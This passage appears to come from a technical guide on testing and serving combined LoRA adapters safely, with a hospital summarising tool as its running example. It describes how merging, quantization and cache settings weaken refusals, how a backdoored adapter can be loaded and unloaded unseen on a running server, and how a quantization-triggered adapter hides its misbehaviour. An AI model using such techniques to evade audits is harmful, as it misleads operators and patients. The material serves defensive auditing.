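
| What the team tests | Number of tests | Time on one card |
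|---|---|---|
| 200 single adapters | 200 | 33 hours |
| Every pair of the 200 | 19,900 | 138 days |
| Every triple of the 200 | 1,313,400 | 25 years |
| 10,000 single adapters | 10,000 | 69 days |
| Every pair of the 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 950 years |

With a thousand cards, a hub could test the 50 million pairs in about a year. The same 10,000 adapters form about 167 billion triples. Ding makes a similar calculation and concludes that a hub of this size can't test every combination.

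These figures are based on one way of combining each pair. If the integrator can set the two weights in steps of 0.1, with both positive and summing to one, each pair has nine possible weightings. PEFT's merging function offers eleven methods, so 19,900 pairs have nearly 2 million configurations, not counting changes to the numerical precision or the prompt template.

The work also grows with each approval. The 201st adapter requires one test on its own, 200 tests in pairs and 19,900 in triples. A new version of an adapter also invalidates every earlier test of a combination that included that adapter.

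Testing a random sample of pairs can show that failures are rare, but not that a particular pair is safe. If a team tests 300 of the 19,900 pairs and none fails, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. That still allows about 200 faulty pairs, and the team wouldn't know which they are. People also combine adapters that suit the same product, rather than choosing them at random, and those adapters may be more likely than average to affect the same kinds of request.

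### Routers that choose adapters for each request

Counting at least gives a definite number of pairs. A router that picks and weights adapters for each request removes even that. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, describe one with a pool of 260 adapters. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The software runs the request through the base model once with all 260 adapters attached.
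2. In the model's last block, it measures how strongly each adapter responds to the request's final token.
3. It keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and gives each a weight equal to its score divided by the total.
4. It adds the adapters' outputs in those proportions while the model writes its answer.

There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 20 adapters from 260. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 12 trillion years. Those tests still wouldn't cover every combination of weights, because the weights can take any value. If three adapters score 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A slightly different request might give scores of 5, 4 and 1, which would change the weights to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and produce a different model.

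Similar requests can produce different mixtures. When Lee and colleagues compared the five top-ranked adapters for two requests to sort words alphabetically, only two adapters appeared in both lists. A tester who tried one of those requests would therefore have learned little about the mixture used for the other. For two requests to describe a pub, however, all five adapters were the same.

When the registry owner adds an adapter, the new one may also push another out of the top 20 and change the weights of the rest, even for requests unrelated to the new adapter's purpose. PEFT's Arrow router has the same problem at a finer scale because it chooses adapters for each token.

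An integrator can reduce the number of possible mixtures by choosing fewer adapters for each one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, choosing 3 adapters instead of 20 lowered task performance only modestly. A limit of 3 leaves 2,895,620 possible sets, far fewer than before but still too many to test. The weights would also vary from request to request unless the integrator fixed them.

### Reasons to expect fewer failures

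Most possible combinations will never run. The hospital uses one pair of adapters at one pair of weights. A company with 200 approved adapters and 30 products, each with a fixed merge, has 30 configurations to test. Adapters for different base models don't normally combine, so if the 200 adapters divide evenly among four base models, they form 4,900 pairs instead of 19,900. These limits make the problem manageable for an integrator that fixes its merges. They don't help a hub, which can't know what its users will combine, or an operator whose router continually creates new mixtures.

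Lee and colleagues also argue that interference within a mixture is likely to be limited, because low-rank corrections can change the model in only a few directions, which lowers the risk of a large-scale conflict. But a small change, well within the capacity of a rank-16 adapter, can be enough to affect refusals. When Ma and colleagues altered a single direction in each layer of Qwen, harmful answers rose from 20% to 64%, while scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by about one point each.

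The paper also argues that the router gives little weight to irrelevant adapters. A test of a related claim put under-trained adapters in the pool. That group's share of selections was 20%, down from 43% when all the adapters were well trained. The router therefore selects better adapters more often, but it does not exclude poor ones.

Lee and colleagues measured interference directly by checking whether the selected adapters pushed the model's internal signals in opposite directions. About 16% of pairs did, which is about 30 of the 190 pairs formed by the twenty adapters in each request. Task performance remained good, which suggests that these conflicts did little damage to the tasks. But adapters can also interact by pushing in the same direction. Both adapters in the first toy example push the refusal score the same way, so they would have counted as compatible by this measure. The experiments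 tested task performance but not refusals, so they offer little evidence about safety.

Authors can also train adapters to interfere less. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) keeps each adapter's A matrix at its random starting values and trains only part of B. Two random A matrices of this size almost certainly point in nearly unrelated directions, so the adapters' corrections hardly overlap. When merged, adapters trained this way lost less performance than ordinary LoRA adapters.

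Corrections that don't overlap in the weights can still affect the same decision, though. In the earlier two-by-two example, one adapter changed only the first output and the other only the second. If a later layer subtracts both outputs from the refusal score, the reductions add up even though the corrections share no entries. Zhang and colleagues considered merging a separate safety adapter into the model but concluded that this may not be enough where users need strong guarantees. They prefer to train each adapter on safety examples before its main task.

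*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters that each let authorised professionals ask about one normally restricted subject, and penalises changes to the model's internal signals on everything else. If each adapter makes almost no change outside its own subject, the combined adapters should do what each does separately. In one test with two adapters combined, refusal rates on the two chosen subjects fell to 6.6% and 12.2%, as intended, and refusals on other subjects remained intact.

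This is direct evidence that adapters can combine predictably, but even single adapters sometimes affected subjects they weren't meant to change. On Llama 3.1, an adapter for chemical security questions also lowered refusals on biosecurity questions, from 93.3% to 75.2%. One for cybersecurity lowered refusals of general harmful requests from 99.3% to 85.2%. If two adapters had unintended effects on the same subject, those effects could add up. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that closely related subjects may need extra measures to resolve conflicts, and that gaps in the training examples can let changes spread to related requests.

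Both approaches depend on how the author trained the adapter, so an integrator can't apply them to a finished adapter from a hub. Separation by subject also works best when each request concerns only one adapter's subject. The hospital needs both of its adapters for every note, so each would operate in its own domain, where its training allows it to change the model most.

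## Testing the configuration that will be deployed

An integrator can test every combination of adapters it allows, but not every one people might build. The registry owner should therefore decide which combinations people may deploy before testing starts.

### Limiting the number of configurations

Suppose the integrator's internal registry holds 12 approved adapters for one family of base model. Its products use two versions of the base model, each at two precisions, and the registry owner allows at most two adapters to be active at once. That allows 79 sets of adapters: one with none, 12 with one and 66 (12 × 11 / 2) with two. Each set can run on four combinations of base version and precision, which gives 316 configurations. At five minutes each, testing them all takes about 26 GPU-hours, or just over a day on one graphics card.

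Allowing a third active adapter adds 220 sets and nearly quadruples the work:

| Most adapters active at once | Sets | Configurations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 52 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 79 | 316 | 26 |
| 3 | 299 | 1,196 | 100 |
| 4 | 794 | 3,176 | 265 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,365 |

These totals hold only if each set has one weighting and one merging method, and every product uses the same prompt template and serving software. Allowing three weightings for each pair would raise the number of configurations from 316 to 844. Allowing only one weighting per set also rules out a router like the one Lee and colleagues describe, whose weights change with every request.

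A five-minute test can reveal a large failure, such as a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests, but it will miss a small one. It will also sometimes fail a sound configuration by chance. If the chance is 5% per test, about 16 of the 316 tests will be false alarms, so the team should repeat failed tests with fresh questions. Any configuration chosen for a product then needs a much longer test.

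### What has to match production

An adapter has to be made for the exact version of the base model it will run on. Aharon and colleagues found that two of four candidate adapters for version 0.3 of a Mistral model were actually made for version 0.1 or 0.2. The corrections in those two adapters were of normal size, so only the version check revealed the mismatch.

The merging method can matter as much as the choice of adapters. The same researchers merged their four sound Llama adapters in five ways. Before merging, the scores were 70.7% on mathematics and 62.8% on programming. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, gave 71.2% and 54.3%, while DARE gave 62.2% and 45.7%.

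The record should include the sign as well as the size of each adapter's weight. When Aharon and colleagues ran a small search for the best mathematics score, the best setting gave the mathematics adapter a weight of −0.5, which subtracts its correction. On the full tests, that setting did worse than halving all four corrections.

The prompt template affects behaviour too. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code gave more bad answers to general questions when testers laid the questions out like the training data. Models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers in any layout. The summarising adapter learned from notes in one layout, so a tester who sends it bare questions may miss a fault that appears only in that layout. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a safety-minded system prompt and template together raised refusals of malicious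 requests by an average of 12.5%, with no refusals of harmless ones. A team that tests with such a prompt and deploys without it will overestimate the product's safety.

Serving software can change a model's answers even if its weights stay the same. As a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for the text so far in the KV cache, and using fewer bits for them saves memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested two 8-bit cache settings in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Under one setting, a Qwen model answered 30.3% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, and under the other it answered 7.1%. The weights were at full precision throughout, so recording only their precision would not have revealed the cause.

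Perplexity, the usual measure of text quality, tracks how badly a model predicts text and may not reveal a loss of refusals. With a simulated 4-bit cache, a Mistral model lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Other models kept their refusals until the cache was down to 2 bits, so the integrator can't assume that one cache setting is safe for every model.

A model's answer can depend on which other requests the server is handling, because software usually processes several requests together in a batch. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found this effect in answers from models quantized with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method. In each of six models, rearranging the batch changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as quantization had. NF4, a 4-bit method, did not have this problem.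 *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) likewise identifies the serving program as a source of differences in test results. Testers should therefore use the production server's software, settings and batch sizes.

### How harmless quantization affects safety

Quantization can weaken refusals even if nobody has tampered with the model. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of them, text quality improved or barely changed while refusals of harmful requests fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. A team that tested only quality would probably have approved all ten.

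Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization made harmful answers less likely in one test and more likely in another. On prompts written to get around refusals, a 4-bit Llama model with 3 billion weights complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% at full precision. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious but no better at recognising harm. A 4-bit Qwen model was more likely to continue a harmful answer when the tester supplied the opening words. Neither model changed significantly when Kaya used a 4-bit format from another tool, llama.cpp.

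Kadadekar tested the same Llama model in AWQ and GPTQ formats and found that it refused 21 to 23 points less often. The two studies used different prompts and tools, so nobody can tell from them which difference reversed the result. Either way, "4-bit" is too vague for a test record. The integrator should record the quantization method, the tool and its version, and should compare each quantized model with its own original.

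The average effect of quantization may be modest. Abbas and colleagues estimated that 4-bit quantization raised harmful answers by 2.6 points across eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Their keyword detector showed a larger change, a 4.7-point drop in refusals, even after they corrected it. Before the correction, it had found only a third of the refusals that human readers identified, in a sample chosen partly to include its known failures. Testers should check their automated judge against human readers both before and after quantization, because a judge whose errors change with precision can create a false effect.

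These three studies tested models without adapters. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a model with an adapter. A harmless public adapter that classifies the sentiment of financial news scored 95.6 out of 100 at full precision. When the base model was quantized to 4 bits, the adapter scored 95.8 with GPTQ but only 78.7 with AWQ.

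### The paired audit

An adapter can also pass every test at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes the base model. To catch this, Li, Zhu and colleagues propose running the same inputs in both states and counting new errors:

1. The tester collects inputs with known acceptable answers and sorts them into groups, such as notes that mention an allergy and notes that mention a dose.
2. The tester runs every input through the full-precision model and the quantized model, with the same adapter, the same prompts and no random sampling.
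3. In each group, the tester counts the inputs that the model handled correctly at full precision but got wrong after quantization, then divides by the number of inputs in the group.
4. If any group's share exceeds the tolerance set for it, the configuration fails.

The new-error rate counts the errors that quantization introduces, without subtracting the ones it fixes. Suppose the hospital's tool summarizes 57 of 60 allergy notes correctly both at full precision and after quantization. Accuracy is 95% both times, but if quantization fixed three summaries and spoiled three others, the new-error rate is 3/60, or 5%.

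For refusals, the tester must also state the denominator. Suppose the model refuses 30 of 60 harmful requests at full precision and answers 6 of those 30 after quantization. Those 6 are 10% of all the requests, but 20% by Xu and colleagues' measure, which counts only requests that the model originally refused.

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the audit on all 15 combinations of three tasks and five quantization methods, with 60 inputs per group. It rejected the harmful adapter in every trial for 14 combinations and in 99% of trials for the other. It wrongly rejected the harmless adapter in 4% of trials for one combination, 1% for another and none for the rest. Each task had only one harmful and one harmless adapter, and the trials differed only in the inputs, so the results don't show how often the audit would reject harmless adapters in general.

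The tolerances were also loose, at 12.5% for one task and 50% for the other two. A 50% tolerance would allow 30 of the hospital's 60 allergy notes to go wrong. But a tolerance of zero isn't realistic for every kind of answer. Kaya's 8-bit models had the same overall rates of harmful answers as the originals, within sampling error, yet the automated judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of individual prompts. The integrator can demand almost no new errors on plain facts such as allergies, but for refusals it should limit the change in the overall rate.

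The audit can only find faults that its inputs trigger, and it can't detect a fault that is present in both states. The integrator still needs to compare the model with and without the adapters.

The test also has to build the quantized model the way production does. An engineer can merge the adapters and then quantize the result, or quantize the base and keep the adapters separate. In Li, Zhu and colleagues' tests, merging first almost eliminated the misbehaviour under one quantization method but left almost all of it under another. The best repair was to retrain the adapter on the quantized base with up to 256 trusted examples, though replacing a suspect adapter is safer.

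### Pairwise testing from software engineering

Software engineers use pairwise testing to test many settings in a few runs. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that most software failures depend on one setting or on two together. In one NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. Pairwise testing therefore uses a small number of runs that together include every pair of values. In NIST's example, 10 runs cover every pair for an application with 72 possible combinations of operating system, browser and other components.

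For parts that are either on or off, the runs must show each pair in all four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the formula for the smallest number of runs. N runs can cover as many parts as there are ways to choose N/2 items, rounded up, from N − 1. Six runs can cover 10 parts and seven can cover 15, so 12 adapters need seven. With the adapters labelled A to L, this schedule works:

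| Run | Adapters switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | All twelve |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | E, F, G, H |
| 4 | A, E, I, J |
| 5 | B, F, K, L |
| 6 | C, G, I, K |
| 7 | D, H, J, L |

Testing this way takes seven runs instead of 79, but the registry allows none of the seven configurations because each has at least four active adapters. For 30 of the 66 pairs, including A and F, the only run with both adapters active is the one with all twelve active.

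The extra adapters can hide a fault. Suppose A and F, like the two adapters in the refusal-score example, together push the score to −0.2, so the model answers a harmful request. If C raises the score by 0.5 and the other adapters don't affect it, the score in run 1 is 0.3, so the model refuses and the tester wrongly records A and F as a safe pair.

Software engineers call this masking. Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing*, found it in two widely used open-source systems. A project page on the same research, *Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, gives the example of a program that crashes before the test reaches the behaviour it was meant to check. The developers then believe they have tested combinations they haven't. A model with twelve adapters might similarly produce such poor text that nobody could judge its refusals.

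*Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling* (2025) applies the method to systems in which only some configurations are valid, such as cars with optional equipment. But if at most two adapters can be active at once, the method saves no runs, because each run can include only one pair and covering 66 pairs takes 66 runs.

Testing each adapter with other adapters does not replace testing the pair that will be deployed. Ding studied two adapters that were harmful when combined with each other. When each was combined with an unrelated coding adapter instead, the rates of harmful answers stayed at 4.3% and 16.4%, compared with 16.0% for the coding adapter alone, so only a test of the exact pair would have exposed the problem.

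Pairwise testing is more useful for the other settings. If the hospital's pair of adapters might run on two base versions, two precisions, two templates and two versions of the serving software, there are 16 possible configurations, but five runs cover every pair of settings. The integrator can therefore find out early, with little testing, which settings cause trouble. NIST warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's faults, and its figures come from ordinary software rather than merged models. The integrator should still test the exact configuration it intends to deploy.

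### Alternatives to free combination

Allowing only one adapter at a time reduces the 316 configurations to 52. The hospital could still get German summaries in two passes, with the summarising adapter writing in English and the German adapter translating the result. This would roughly double the computation and the waiting time. The translation could also drop a warning that the first pass had kept, so the integrator would have to test both passes together.

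An allowlist is a list of tested sets, and the serving software rejects anything else. Screening each pair across the four base and precision combinations takes 20 minutes, and each product also needs a longer test. But teams must wait for a test before they can try a new combination in production, which may tempt them to bypass the registry. An allowlist is probably the best choice for a company with a few fixed products.

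The integrator could also train one adapter on the combined data for both jobs. In *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026), five adapters trained separately and then merged did worse than one adapter trained on all five subjects, although the comparison favours the paper's own training method. A single adapter would remove the risk of two adapters interacting, but the integrator would need data from both the university group and the vendor, and the vendor may well refuse. The integrator would also have to pay for training and repeat every check on the new adapter. A bad example from either source could affect the whole adapter, and nobody could remove one skill without retraining.

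Compressing the two finished adapters into one needs no data, but the adapters can still interact. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a way to do this, warns that the model's behaviour can become harder to trace to a particular adapter provider or data source.

Another option is to leave adapter combinations unrestricted and check the answers with a filter outside the model, which adds computing and a short delay to each answer. Abbas and colleagues compared two filters with human labels on 86 answers. WildGuard, a model with 7 billion weights, caught 81.5% of the harmful answers, and 78.6% of the answers it flagged were harmful. A Llama Guard model with 1 billion weights caught 55.6%, and half of the answers it flagged were harmless. The sample is small, but a filter that misses nearly one in five harmful answers can't replace testing.

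Such filters wouldn't detect a missing allergy either, because a summary that omits an allergy looks harmless. The hospital could add a simple program that compares the drugs, doses and allergies in each note with those in its summary. Abbreviations and German drug names would cause some errors, but the program would work whatever caused the omission.

### When to test again

A test result expires when any part of the configuration changes. For the registry of 12 adapters, the short tests would take:

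| Change | What to retest | Configurations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thirteenth adapter | The adapter alone and with each of the other 12 | 52 | 4.3 |
| A new version of one adapter | The adapter alone and with each of the other 11 | 48 | 4 |
| New weights or merging method for one pair | That pair | 4 | 0.3 |
| A new version of one base model, or a new quantization method in place of one of the two precisions | Every set that uses it | 158 | 13 |
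| A new prompt template, serving program, cache setting or sampling setting | Everything | 316 | 26 |

Removing an adapter from the registry requires no new tests, because the remaining sets are unchanged, but removing one from a product leaves a smaller set that needs its own long test.

A new version counts as a change even if the author used the same training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models trained identically except for the random seed. Their safety scores varied so much that a researcher who had trained only one could have drawn a different conclusion. The paper also measured safety at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, so testers should use the production setting.

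If a product merges several adapters, adding another means testing the old skills as well as the new one. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that common merging methods rebuild the whole merge for each new adapter, which changes the skills already in it.

### The hospital's test plan

The hospital's tool uses one base version and one pair of adapters, merged at 0.7 and 0.3 and then quantized to 4 bits. The deployed configuration is therefore a single one, but the integrator needs five other runs to interpret its results:

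| Run | Adapters | Precision | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 16 bits | Reference for refusals |
| 2 | Summarising, at 0.7 | 16 bits | Effect of this adapter alone |
| 3 | German, at 0.3 | 16 bits | Effect of this adapter alone |
| 4 | Both | 16 bits | Interactions between the adapters |
| 5 | Both | 8 bits | Variation under mild rounding |
| 6 | Both | 4 bits | Decision to deploy |

All six runs use the production template, serving software and cache settings. The hospital and the integrator agree on the pass criteria before the first run. These limits are examples, and the hospital's clinicians should set the real ones:

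| What the testers count | Inputs | Run 6 passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing allergies and wrong doses | 4,750 notes | There is at most one error |
| Other facts lost after quantization | The same notes, in groups of at least 300 | New errors since run 4 are at most 2% in every group |
| Refusals lost on harmful requests | 1,500 requests | The 95% range for the net loss since run 1 stays below 5 points |
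| Needless refusals of notes about overdoses or abuse | 1,500 notes | The 95% range for the net increase since run 1 stays below 2 points |
| Facts omitted for one kind of patient but not another | 500 pairs of notes each for sex, age and nationality | The 95% range for each difference stays within 3 points |

If the test finds at most one serious error in 4,750 notes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%, or one serious error every two days at 500 summaries a day. Finding no errors in 3,000 notes would support the same limit, but a good model would fail that test more often. If the true rate were 0.02%, the model would fail the 3,000-note test about 45% of the time and the 4,750-note test about 25% of the time.

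To avoid reading all 4,750 summaries, the integrator can write notes with known allergies and doses, then use a program to check whether the summaries include them. Invented notes tend to be tidier than real ones, so clinicians should also read summaries of a few hundred real notes with identifying details removed. The integrator should rerun 300 notes under a realistic load, in several orders, to see whether other requests in the same batch change the summaries.

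The six runs produce 64,500 answers, which take about nine hours at two answers a second. If run 6 fails but run 4 meets the same limits, the integrator should try 8 bits or another quantization method. If run 4 also fails but runs 2 and 3 don't, the adapters are interacting badly, and the integrator can lower their weights, replace one of them or switch to two passes. It should test any new configuration on fresh notes, because repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes the same questions may fix only its answers to those questions.

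## Approving, serving and withdrawing adapters in an internal registry

After testing, the integrator has to make sure that the live server runs the tested configuration. It must also be able to remove an adapter everywhere if someone later finds a fault in it. Companies usually use an internal registry for both.

### From quarantine to production

A model registry numbers every version of a model and keeps notes about it. In MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine-learning models, engineers can attach notes called tags to a version, such as "validation_status: approved". They can also give it an alias, a movable name such as "champion" that points to one version. If an engineer moves the alias from version 3 to version 4, software that loads the model by that alias gets version 4 on its next load.

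AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* lists three statuses for a model version in Amazon's cloud registry: pending, approved and rejected. In projects that use Amazon's ready-made templates, changing a version's status to approved starts its deployment.

Container registries, which store packaged software, can also hold adapters, but some serving platforms can't load adapters from them. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* explains that KServe has only one slot for a model from a container registry, and the base model uses it. Its workaround is to download the adapter to a storage volume, which creates another copy to track.

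The hospital's adapters could pass through three stages:

| Stage | Which machines can read the files | What the adapter needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Isolated machines that run the file checks | Known source, acceptable licence, clean file checks |
| Testing | Test servers | A configuration that passes its tests |
| Production | Live servers, which can't change the files | |

MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* describes a similar arrangement, in which each stage has its own permissions and an engineer promotes a version by copying it to the next stage.

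### What an approval covers

Suppose the registry owner tags the German adapter "approved" after the hospital's tests. Three months later, another team at the integrator finds the tag while building a chatbot for pharmacies. It loads the German adapter at full strength on a newer version of the base model, together with an adapter for questions about drugs. Nobody has broken a rule, but the hospital tested the German adapter at a weight of 0.3, with a different partner adapter and base version, so its tests provide almost no evidence about the chatbot.

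Registry software makes this mistake easy because it attaches approval to one version of one item. Amazon's service can register each adapter as a separate package, according to AWS's *Get recommendations for models with LoRA adapters*. Companies can also let teams in other accounts find registered models, which AWS's *Cross-account discoverability* presents as a way to avoid duplicated work. A team that finds an adapter this way may know nothing about the product the adapter was approved for.

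Automatic rollback has the same weakness. When someone rejects an approved version, Amazon's templates deploy the latest version that is still approved. If the integrator rejected version 5 of the German adapter, the service could deploy version 4, even if nobody had tested version 4 with the current summarising adapter.

The integrator can avoid this confusion by using two words. An adapter that has passed its own checks is "admitted", which means that teams may test it in a product. Only a deployed configuration can be "approved". The integrator registers each configuration as a separate item, in a short file like this:

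| Entry | Hospital's tool |
|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the merged 4-bit model and its build record |
| Serving | Program and version, cache and sampling settings, hash of the prompt template |
| Tests | Hashes of the questions and results, with the date |
| Permitted use | German summaries of clinicians' notes |
| People | Who submitted the configuration and who approved it |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |

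The hash of this file can serve as the configuration's name. If someone changes the German adapter's weight from 0.3 to 0.4, the build record changes, so the configuration gets a new hash that nobody has approved. The team should write the entries in the same order each time, because reordering them would also change the hash. With this naming scheme, the pharmacy team would find an admitted adapter but no approved configuration that matches its plan, and would know to run its own tests.

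### Controls before deployment

The person who submits a configuration shouldn't be able to approve it. Prowler, a maker of cloud security software, recommends limiting who can approve models in Amazon's registry. Access to change the test code should be limited too. AWS lets a program automatically approve versions that pass a test, so anyone who can lower the pass mark can in effect approve a model.

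The registry should also block overwriting of existing versions, so even a one-word correction gets a new version number. Live servers should request a configuration by its hash. If they use an alias instead, anyone who can move the alias can change what the hospital runs.

Specifying a fixed version works only if the serving software loads that version. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in vLLM before version 0.22.0. Even when an operator specified an exact revision of a model, vLLM could load some of its code, weights or image-processing files from the default revision. The flaw isn't specific to adapters, but it could have changed the base model an adapter runs on. A server that loads everything from approved local copies and has no access to the hub can't fetch a newer revision.

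The serving system can check the model's signature again before it starts. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software containers across many computers. The add-on verifies the model's files and blocks the container from starting if the check fails. It checks only workloads that carry a certain label, so if an engineer forgets the label, the check is skipped without an error. It also runs only when Kubernetes creates the workload, so it would miss a file that someone replaced later. Sigstore called the add-on alpha software in that undated post, and Red Hat now lists a packaged version in its catalogue.

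An expiry date makes someone review a configuration again, perhaps with a detector that didn't exist when the team approved it. But a clinical tool shouldn't suddenly stop working because a reviewer is away, so the registry can warn the hospital a month ahead and let a named person grant one short extension.

### One server, many adapters

The hospital's two adapters are merged into one model, which can run on its own server. The integrator's other products may share a server. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that one base model with many separate adapters uses far less memory than many merged models.

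Sharing also saves computation. For request number k, the server needs

Wxₖ + BₖAₖxₖ

where xₖ is the input and BₖAₖ is the correction from the adapter that the request names. The server can multiply all the inputs by W together, then add each request's own small correction. *S-LoRA* (2023) introduced a system that keeps every adapter in the computer's main memory and copies an adapter to the graphics card only when a request needs it. It served thousands of adapters from a single card. In large clusters, each server may hold only some of the adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example with 500 adapters of 2 gigabytes each, or a terabyte in total.

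On a shared server, the adapter name in a request determines which correction the user gets. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, vLLM currently applies at most one adapter to each prompt. An integrator who wanted to apply both of the hospital's adapters to the same prompt would have to combine them into one first. If both had rank 16, the exact "cat" method would produce an adapter of rank 32. KServe gives vLLM's default maximum rank as 16, so the operator would have to raise that limit.

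Some serving settings change how an adapter behaves without changing its files. For example, one vLLM option applies adapters only to certain matrices, which can save time. If the summarising adapter's author had trained corrections for seven kinds of matrix and the server applied only one, users would get a model that nobody had tested, even though every hash was correct. This setting belongs in the configuration record too.

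A shared server may also expose one user's data to another. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites research in which shared KV caches leaked parts of other people's prompts. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a flaw that could copy one user's output into the answer to another request in the same batch. In a hospital, that could put one patient's details into another's summary. The hospital therefore has good reason to pay for its own server.

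### Loading adapters while the server runs

If a server loads adapters only at startup, as KServe does, a check at that point covers every adapter the server will use until it restarts. Other systems let engineers add adapters to a running server, which avoids interrupting other users' requests. According to AWS's *Fine-tune models with adapter inference components*, Amazon's service attaches an adapter to a running base model when an engineer supplies the adapter's storage address.

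vLLM leaves runtime loading off unless the operator changes two settings. vLLM's *Security* page warns that it is "not a secure operation" and should be open only to trusted administrators. Even so, some systems built on vLLM depend on it, and AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists the setting as a prerequisite.

Once runtime loading is on, an administrator can load an adapter, unload it or replace it with another under the same name. An optional plug-in loads adapters automatically. According to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*, when a request names an adapter that isn't loaded, the plug-in looks for a folder with that name, checks that the configuration file names the right base model, loads the adapter and keeps it for later requests. These steps do not include checking a hash, signature or approval. Anyone who can save an adapter folder in the right place and send a request can therefore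 put that adapter into service. Another plug-in fetches adapters from Hugging Face, and vLLM advises against using it in production.

vLLM's API key isn't enough to control who can load adapters. The same key covers the endpoints for loading adapters and for inference requests, so an application that holds it to send requests can also load adapters. Several other endpoints need no key, including one that can update the model's weights. vLLM recommends putting the server behind a gateway that forwards requests only to listed endpoints. GitLab's list also includes a flaw that let people use the server without the key.

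At least two published flaws directly involve adapter loading, both in SGLang, another serving program. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that an attacker could run commands on an SGLang server without logging in, by sending pickle data to an endpoint that loads adapters. SGLang's filter for dangerous pickle instructions was incomplete. An internal registry that rejects pickle files can't prevent this attack, because the data never passes through the registry. No patch was available at the time, and CERT/CC advised operators to restrict network access and disable unused endpoints. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw in which a bad adapter path triggers an internal error.

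Red Hat published one vendor's answer to these risks on 2 September 2026, and much of it relies on products that Red Hat sells. It first demonstrated the danger on a test server. Someone loaded a backdoored adapter, used it and unloaded it, after which the server's model list showed only the clean base model. To prevent this, Red Hat recommends the following:

- Load approved adapters only at startup, from a private registry and by hash.
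- Scan new containers for the runtime-loading setting, and block any workload that uses it.
- Let only the company's gateway reach the model server.
- Raise an alert if a new caller appears or the model list changes.

These measures are sensible, but an integrator should adapt the examples before using them. Red Hat says its network rules would stop stolen data from leaving, yet the sample rule restricts only incoming traffic. The application that sends emails or runs other tools for the model is often on a different machine and also needs limits on outgoing traffic. The sample deployment rule also blocks every value of the runtime-loading setting, including the value that turns runtime loading off.

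PEFTGuard and similar detectors have found such backdoors by scanning an adapter's weights, when the backdoors resembled those in the detectors' training data. Red Hat's claim that nobody can find them this way is therefore too strong, but a scan may miss unfamiliar backdoors.

### What to log

If a clinician reports that a summary omits an allergy, the integrator needs two kinds of log entry to identify exactly which model wrote it.

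| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| The server loads, replaces or unloads anything | Time, server, the person or program responsible, the configuration's hash, and the hash of each file as the server read it |
| The server answers a request | Request number, time, server, configuration hash, adapter requested, adapter applied, sampling settings and any random seed |

The server should compute the file hashes itself. vLLM's model list shows each adapter's file location and can show its base model, but the list would look the same if the file at that location were replaced. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which proposes a way to serve private adapters, leaves to future research the related problem of checking which adapter was in memory, and which model produced an output, when a server switches between adapters from different owners. A log of requested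 names therefore doesn't prove which adapter was used.

Entries like these might take up 2 kilobytes per summary, or 1 megabyte a day at 500 summaries a day, so the hospital can keep them for as long as it uses the tool. Each entry should point to the note in the hospital's record system instead of copying it, to avoid creating a second store of patient data. The logs should be on another machine, where an intruder on the model server can't edit them.

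A router makes logging harder. For the router that Lee and colleagues describe, each log entry must record 20 adapters and their weights. A router that picks three adapters for each token in each of 32 layers makes 19,200 choices in a 200-token summary.

The log records which adapters were active, but not which one caused the error. In the hospital's merged model, both adapters affect every answer. To separate their effects, the integrator can rerun the note on the test models that each contain only one adapter, then on the full model.

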